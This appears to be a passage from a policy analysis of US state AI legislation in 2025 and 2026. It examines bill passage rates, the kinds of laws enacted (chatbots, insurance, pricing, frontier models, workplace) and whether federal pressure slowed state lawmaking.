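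The rate for all 210 bills may be even higher. Gluck and colleagues, this time including government bills, report that Democrats sponsored 59.5 per cent of the enacted bills and Republicans 40.5 per cent. If fewer than 70 bills were enacted, only a total of 37 or 42 would produce those percentages. That implies a rate of 18 or 20 per cent, about double the one FPF published.

AI clauses in budget bills raise the share of AI bills that become law, because a state has to pass a budget. One bill in New York's budget for the 2026 fiscal year set rules for AI companions and required companies to disclose when an algorithm sets a personalised price. A tracker counts that bill as one AI law, though legislators might have rejected either provision on its own.

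Bills can also lose their AI provisions before becoming law. Arizona and Connecticut legislators removed the AI provisions from two health insurance bills before the governors signed them, according to MultiState. A tracker whose staff don't check the final text would still count both as AI bills that became law.

The national rate also depends on which states the bills come from. Across the five most common AI topics in 2025, New York legislators considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas legislators considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Texas has no regular session in 2026, which alone should lower the national rate this year and makes a jump to 18 per cent more surprising.

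### How AI bills compare with other state bills

Most state bills fail, whatever their subject. MultiState puts the average share that become law at "less than 15%". LexisNexis' *State Legislative Passage Rates*, whose figures date from 2020, puts it at about 20 per cent over a two-year session. Rates range from under 5 per cent in Minnesota and Missouri to over 60 per cent in Utah and Idaho.

The totals for 2025 seem to differ even more. Quorum counted 130,120 bills and 15,951 laws up to 30 June, a rate of 12 per cent. MultiState's rate for AI bills is the same, but the two aren't directly comparable because Quorum's figures cover only half the year. FiscalNote's *2025 State Sessions Recap* reports about 135,500 bills and nearly 29,000 laws, or 21 per cent. Its count of bills is only 4 per cent higher than Quorum's, but its count of laws is about 80 per cent higher. Different rules on resolutions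 may explain some of that gap, but governors also sign many bills after June. FiscalNote also gives an average rate of 28 per cent, which is probably the average of the states' separate rates, in which a small legislature that passes most of its bills counts as much as New York's.

For a full year, 21 per cent is the better comparison, and by that measure AI bills became law a little more than half as often as state bills in general. LexisNexis's 20 per cent is less suitable because it covers two years, and some AI bills from 2025 could still pass in 2026. If MultiState's "less than 15%" is more accurate, the difference between AI bills and state bills in general is only a few percentage points.

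MultiState sees the low share as a sign of disagreement among legislators and resistance from industry. Both probably play a part, but routine legislation may also raise the share of all bills that pass. An interviewee told FiscalNote that around 60 per cent of the bills introduced each year in one state's legislature clean up, revise or update existing law, and that these are usually uncontroversial and more likely to pass. AI is a new subject with few existing statutes to update. If other states also pass many routine bills, AI bills should pass at a lower rate even if legislators are no more divided over AI than over other new policies.

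## What the enacted laws require, and whether federal pressure slowed the states

About one in five of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 place specific duties on companies that build or use AI. MultiState sorts the 144 laws it counted that year into four groups, and deepfake laws are by far the largest group.

| What the laws do | Laws, 2025 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict deepfakes | 67 | Texas SB 441, on removing sexual deepfakes |
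| Place mandates on private developers or deployers | 28 | California SB 53, on frontier models |
| Contain no mandate | 27 | Mississippi SB 2426, on an AI study task force |
| Place mandates on public bodies only | 22 | California SB 524, on police reports written with AI |

Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares the fake, or let the victim sue. A few also bind companies, so the figure of 28 slightly understates how many laws businesses must follow. Texas's SB 441, for example, gives apps and websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

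Very few of the laws apply to AI developers in general. Of the 26 private-sector mandates MultiState had found by November 2025, 15 covered deployers in a single field, such as health care or food delivery. Six covered companion chatbots or AI that poses as a health professional, and one extended Utah's rules on telling customers they are dealing with AI. MultiState classed only the other four as broad mandates on developers. Of those four, California's SB 53 covers only frontier developers, and its AB 853 covers platforms that host generative AI systems. Texas's HB 149 bans certain uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm, and California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. According to MultiState's summaries, neither HB 149 nor AB 316 requires an ordinary developer to test a model or report anything.

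The mandates also come from a minority of states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 laws, enacted by 14 states between 2023 and 2025, that directly or indirectly affect private developers or deployers.

Even a few laws can create a costly patchwork if they contradict each other. Two state laws strictly conflict when no single version of a product is legal in both states. If a company can follow the stricter law everywhere, it may have to spend more or remove features, but it can still sell one product nationwide.

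### Chatbots

In 2025 only California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and enacted 14, according to Scott Babwah Brennen, director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, in Tech Policy Press. Republicans fully controlled the government in eight of the states that enacted them, and Democrats in six. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) now lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

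Most of the 14 laws build on those of California and New York. They require a warning that the chatbot is not human and steps to deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors. A chatbot that always identifies itself as AI would meet the basic disclosure rule in all these states.

The laws differ more in which chatbots they cover and what else they require. California's 2025 law exempts customer service bots, video game bots and voice assistants, while Georgia's SB 540 has no exemption for chatbots embedded in other platforms, according to Engine. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker sorts provisions into 19 kinds of duty, from age checks to limits on advertising. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight.

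On 10 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, one of 13 bills to protect children online. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans, according to Lecher (2026), *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Operators must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the bill. An operator could apply these rules nationwide, which would subject teenagers in other states to time limits that their own legislators had not passed.

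State laws on therapy chatbots conflict. Utah's HB 452 of 2025 lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the chatbot is not human and protect users' data, and it gives suppliers that have certain policies a defence in court. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, Nevada bars AI from practising mental health care, and Maine banned therapy chatbots in 2026. A company can therefore sell a product in Utah that it has to block in the other three states.

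Tennessee's SB 1493 may cause a wider conflict. According to Engine, it lets people sue for $150,000 over AI that a developer knowingly trained to provide emotional support, and lets courts order the developer to retrain the model or shut it down. A warning label wouldn't make such a product legal there. Engine lobbies against laws like this one, so its summary may be broader than courts' reading of the text. In the same session, Tennessee legislators passed SB 1700, which orders a study of how to regulate chatbots.

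### Health insurance and pricing

State AI laws for health insurers closely resemble each other. In 2025 Maryland, Nebraska and Texas restricted the use of AI to deny coverage, and Brennen counted at least six more laws on insurers' use of AI by July 2026, in states as different as Iowa and Washington. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026), these laws usually bar insurers from denying coverage based on AI alone and require a person to review the decision.

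Some states add to this rule. Maryland requires performance reviews and audits of the software. Colorado's HB 1139, enacted in 2026, also bars denials based solely on AI-generated data about a group of patients. An insurer that has a qualified clinician decide every denial would comply with the shared rule everywhere but would still need extra procedures for some states.

Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, describes smaller states adopting health care rules that other states wrote first. That account doesn't support the number in the firm's advice that clients plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks".

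Laws on algorithmic pricing have less in common. California's AB 325 and a New York law for landlords, both from 2025, are meant to stop competitors from using a shared algorithm to coordinate prices. New York's 2025 budget bill requires companies to disclose personalised prices. According to Brennen, Connecticut and Nebraska legislators limited or regulated AI-enabled dynamic pricing in 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) also lists a Maryland law called the Protection from Predatory Pricing Act. A national retailer has to check each law separately, because following New York's disclosure rule does not ensure compliance in a state that limits the practice itself.

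### Frontier models

Legislators copied each other most deliberately on frontier models. The California and New York bills at first differed on definitions, obligations and penalties, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Under the amended act, a company counts as a large frontier developer only if it meets a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

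Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. Illinois legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws and added a yearly independent audit, mandatory from 2028. Connecticut legislators adopted only one part of that model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

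The three states' laws share their main requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a developer can comply with all of them by using the shortest reporting deadline and paying for the Illinois audit. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. The extra cost may be modest because much of California's law codifies practices major companies already say they follow, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out.

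*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the foreign policy think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If legislators there keep to the same model, the number of frontier laws could rise from three to five without requiring much more of developers.

### Colorado's retreat and California's workplace laws

Colorado's 2024 act was the broadest state AI law. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact. Legislators delayed the act in 2025, and SB 189 replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The new law relies on notice requirements and takes effect in January 2027. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. According to the law firm FKKS (2026), it divides liability between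 developers and deployers under existing anti-discrimination law.

Other states also turned away from this approach. Brennen and colleagues report that all of the dozens of comprehensive algorithmic discrimination bills introduced in 2025 failed. Virginia's governor vetoed one that year, and in 2026 the state enacted a law that only orders a study of independent bodies that could assess AI systems. New York's Senate, however, passed a Colorado-style bill and sent it to the Assembly in June 2026.

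With the 2024 act gone, supporters of preemption have lost their best example of a state law that reaches across many industries. States are replacing it with narrower laws, many of them about work. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the bills Newsom signed on 30 September. Employers may no longer rely only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and must disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. Other bills ban the removal of digital watermarks, require developers of clinical decision tools to reduce known bias, and make gene synthesis companies verify their customers.

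Newsom's office calls California's worker protections "first-in-the-nation", but Connecticut had already enacted disclosure rules for layoffs involving AI-assisted decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green. An employer could use the same human review in both states, though it may need separate notices.

### Brennen's count for the first half of 2026

Trump's December 2025 order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money over their AI laws. Brennen counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, which is consistent with the threat having worked. The number of states that had enacted at least one fell further, from 39 to 29. Brennen concluded that federal efforts may have limited the number of states passing AI laws without greatly reducing the number of laws.

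This comparison includes Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, which held regular sessions in 2025 but not in 2026. Brennen doesn't give a figure for each state, but the AI Index attributes 31 laws to these four states in 2025. All four had finished their regular sessions by early June, so their laws probably fall within Brennen's total for the first half, and removing them reverses the result.

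| Measure, at 1 July | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI laws, all states | 121 | 109 | down 10% |
| AI laws, without the four states | about 90 | 109 | up about 21% |
| States with an AI law, all states | 39 | 29 | down 10 |
| States with an AI law, without the four states | 35 | 29 | down 6 |
| Data centre laws, all states | 27 | 28 | up 1 |

The figure of 90 combines two trackers with different rules, so the 21 per cent is only a rough estimate. But the fall of 12 laws disappears if the four states enacted as few as 12 of the 121. Texas had 12 by the AI Index's count. In a separate analysis published by AEI, which covered only five topics, Texas accounted for more than a quarter of 41 bills, or at least 11 laws.

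The fall in the number of states enacting AI laws is harder to discount. Of the 21 states with no new AI law by July, ten were still in session, four had no regular session, and seven had already adjourned. In all of 2025, only four states enacted no AI law.

### Party control and broadband money

Brennen found no simple pattern when testing whether fear of the administration had held some states back more than others. Brennen looked at Republican-led states, which might have slowed more out of loyalty to Trump, and at states with more federal money to lose. By July, about 61 per cent of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers had enacted an AI law, compared with 69 per cent of those where Democrats held all three.

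Even this small gap comes from the legislative calendar. Republicans had full control of 23 states and Democrats of 16, so the percentages correspond to 14 and 11 states. The 23 include Texas, Montana and North Dakota, whose legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Without them the Republican share is 14 of 20, or 70 per cent, almost the same as the Democratic share. But Brennen gives no matching figures for 2025, so Republican states could still have slowed from a higher starting point.

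States with a new AI law had an average of $742.2 million in BEAD broadband funding, compared with $920.9 million for states without one. Brennen expected the gap to narrow and reverse once California enacted a law, with averages of $873.7 million for states with laws and $779.6 million for states without. Those two figures appear to be swapped. Brennen's averages imply that California's share is about $1.86 billion, and moving California into the group with laws raises that group's average to $780 million and lowers the other's to $874 million.

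States without a new AI law therefore still had more BEAD funding on average after California acted, as one would expect if the threat had worked, but only because of Texas. Texas has the largest allocation, about $3.3 billion, and its legislature had no regular session. Without Texas, the average for states with no new AI law falls to about $745 million, below the average for states that enacted one. Total funding is also a crude measure of the threat, since the order puts only part of it at risk.

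### Other reasons for a slower year

Brennen and colleagues predicted in their report on 2025 that 2026 could be slower for reasons unrelated to AI. Four state legislatures hold no session in 2026, and others, such as those in North Carolina and Oregon, hold shorter sessions in even-numbered years, partly to give legislators time to campaign. The number of new deepfake laws may also have fallen because so many states had already passed them, though no published count for 2026 lists them separately.

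The year 2025 is also an imperfect baseline, because Congress was considering the ten-year moratorium while many legislatures were in session that spring. Brennen and colleagues write that the threat of a moratorium seems to have spurred several Democratic-led states to regulate AI, and they name New York's RAISE Act as an example.

State legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 14 June 2026). The same article reported that the White House had shown no sign of going to court against a state AI law or withholding money. That overlooks Colorado, where the Justice Department had joined a suit against the 2024 act before legislators replaced it.

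Colorado is the state most likely to have changed its law under federal pressure. The suit and the court order that paused enforcement may well have hastened the repeal, but they did not start the effort to weaken the act. Its original sponsor had proposed scaling it down in 2025, months before Trump signed the executive order.

### Whether the order changed the subjects of state laws

Brennen also suggests that the order steered legislators towards subjects it exempted from the proposed federal law, especially child safety and data centres. The 14 chatbot laws fit this idea. The number of data centre laws barely changed, but most of the 2025 laws extended tax breaks, while many of the 2026 laws added controls. Oklahoma, for example, now requires electricity companies to charge data centres for the costs they cause, and Washington and Maine cut back tax exemptions.

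These shifts had other causes, however. Brennen acknowledges that both subjects would probably have drawn attention without the order. Brennen and colleagues had predicted more bills on AI and children in a report written before Trump signed the order, and the first data centre laws of the new kind date from 2025. Lecher reports that California legislators named SB 1119 after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Public alarm about such deaths is enough to explain why legislators of both parties took up chatbot regulation.

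Legislators also kept passing laws on subjects the order did not exempt. The new insurance and pricing laws are weak evidence of defiance, because the White House had said it would not target laws that protect consumers. The Illinois frontier law is stronger evidence, because it regulates how companies develop their most powerful models. The administration has consistently opposed such regulation, but the law passed almost unanimously.

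### What later figures add

New York University's center publishes its full count each December and had not released the 2026 edition by early December. If the rest of 2026 follows the pattern of 2025, the 46 states whose legislatures met will end the year with about 143 AI laws. The comparable figure for 2025, again subtracting the AI Index's 31 laws, is about 128. NCSL's doubtful total of 280 would mean a much larger rise, and no published year-end figure shows a fall.

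The number of states enacting AI laws could still end up lower than in 2025. California has enacted AI laws since July, and if the other nine states then in session did too, the total would be 39, compared with 42 among the same 46 states in 2025. Governors may since have signed bills in some of the seven states whose sessions had ended without enacting an AI law, which would narrow the gap. Brennen doesn't name those seven, so it is unclear whether the order, a short session or something else kept them from passing one.
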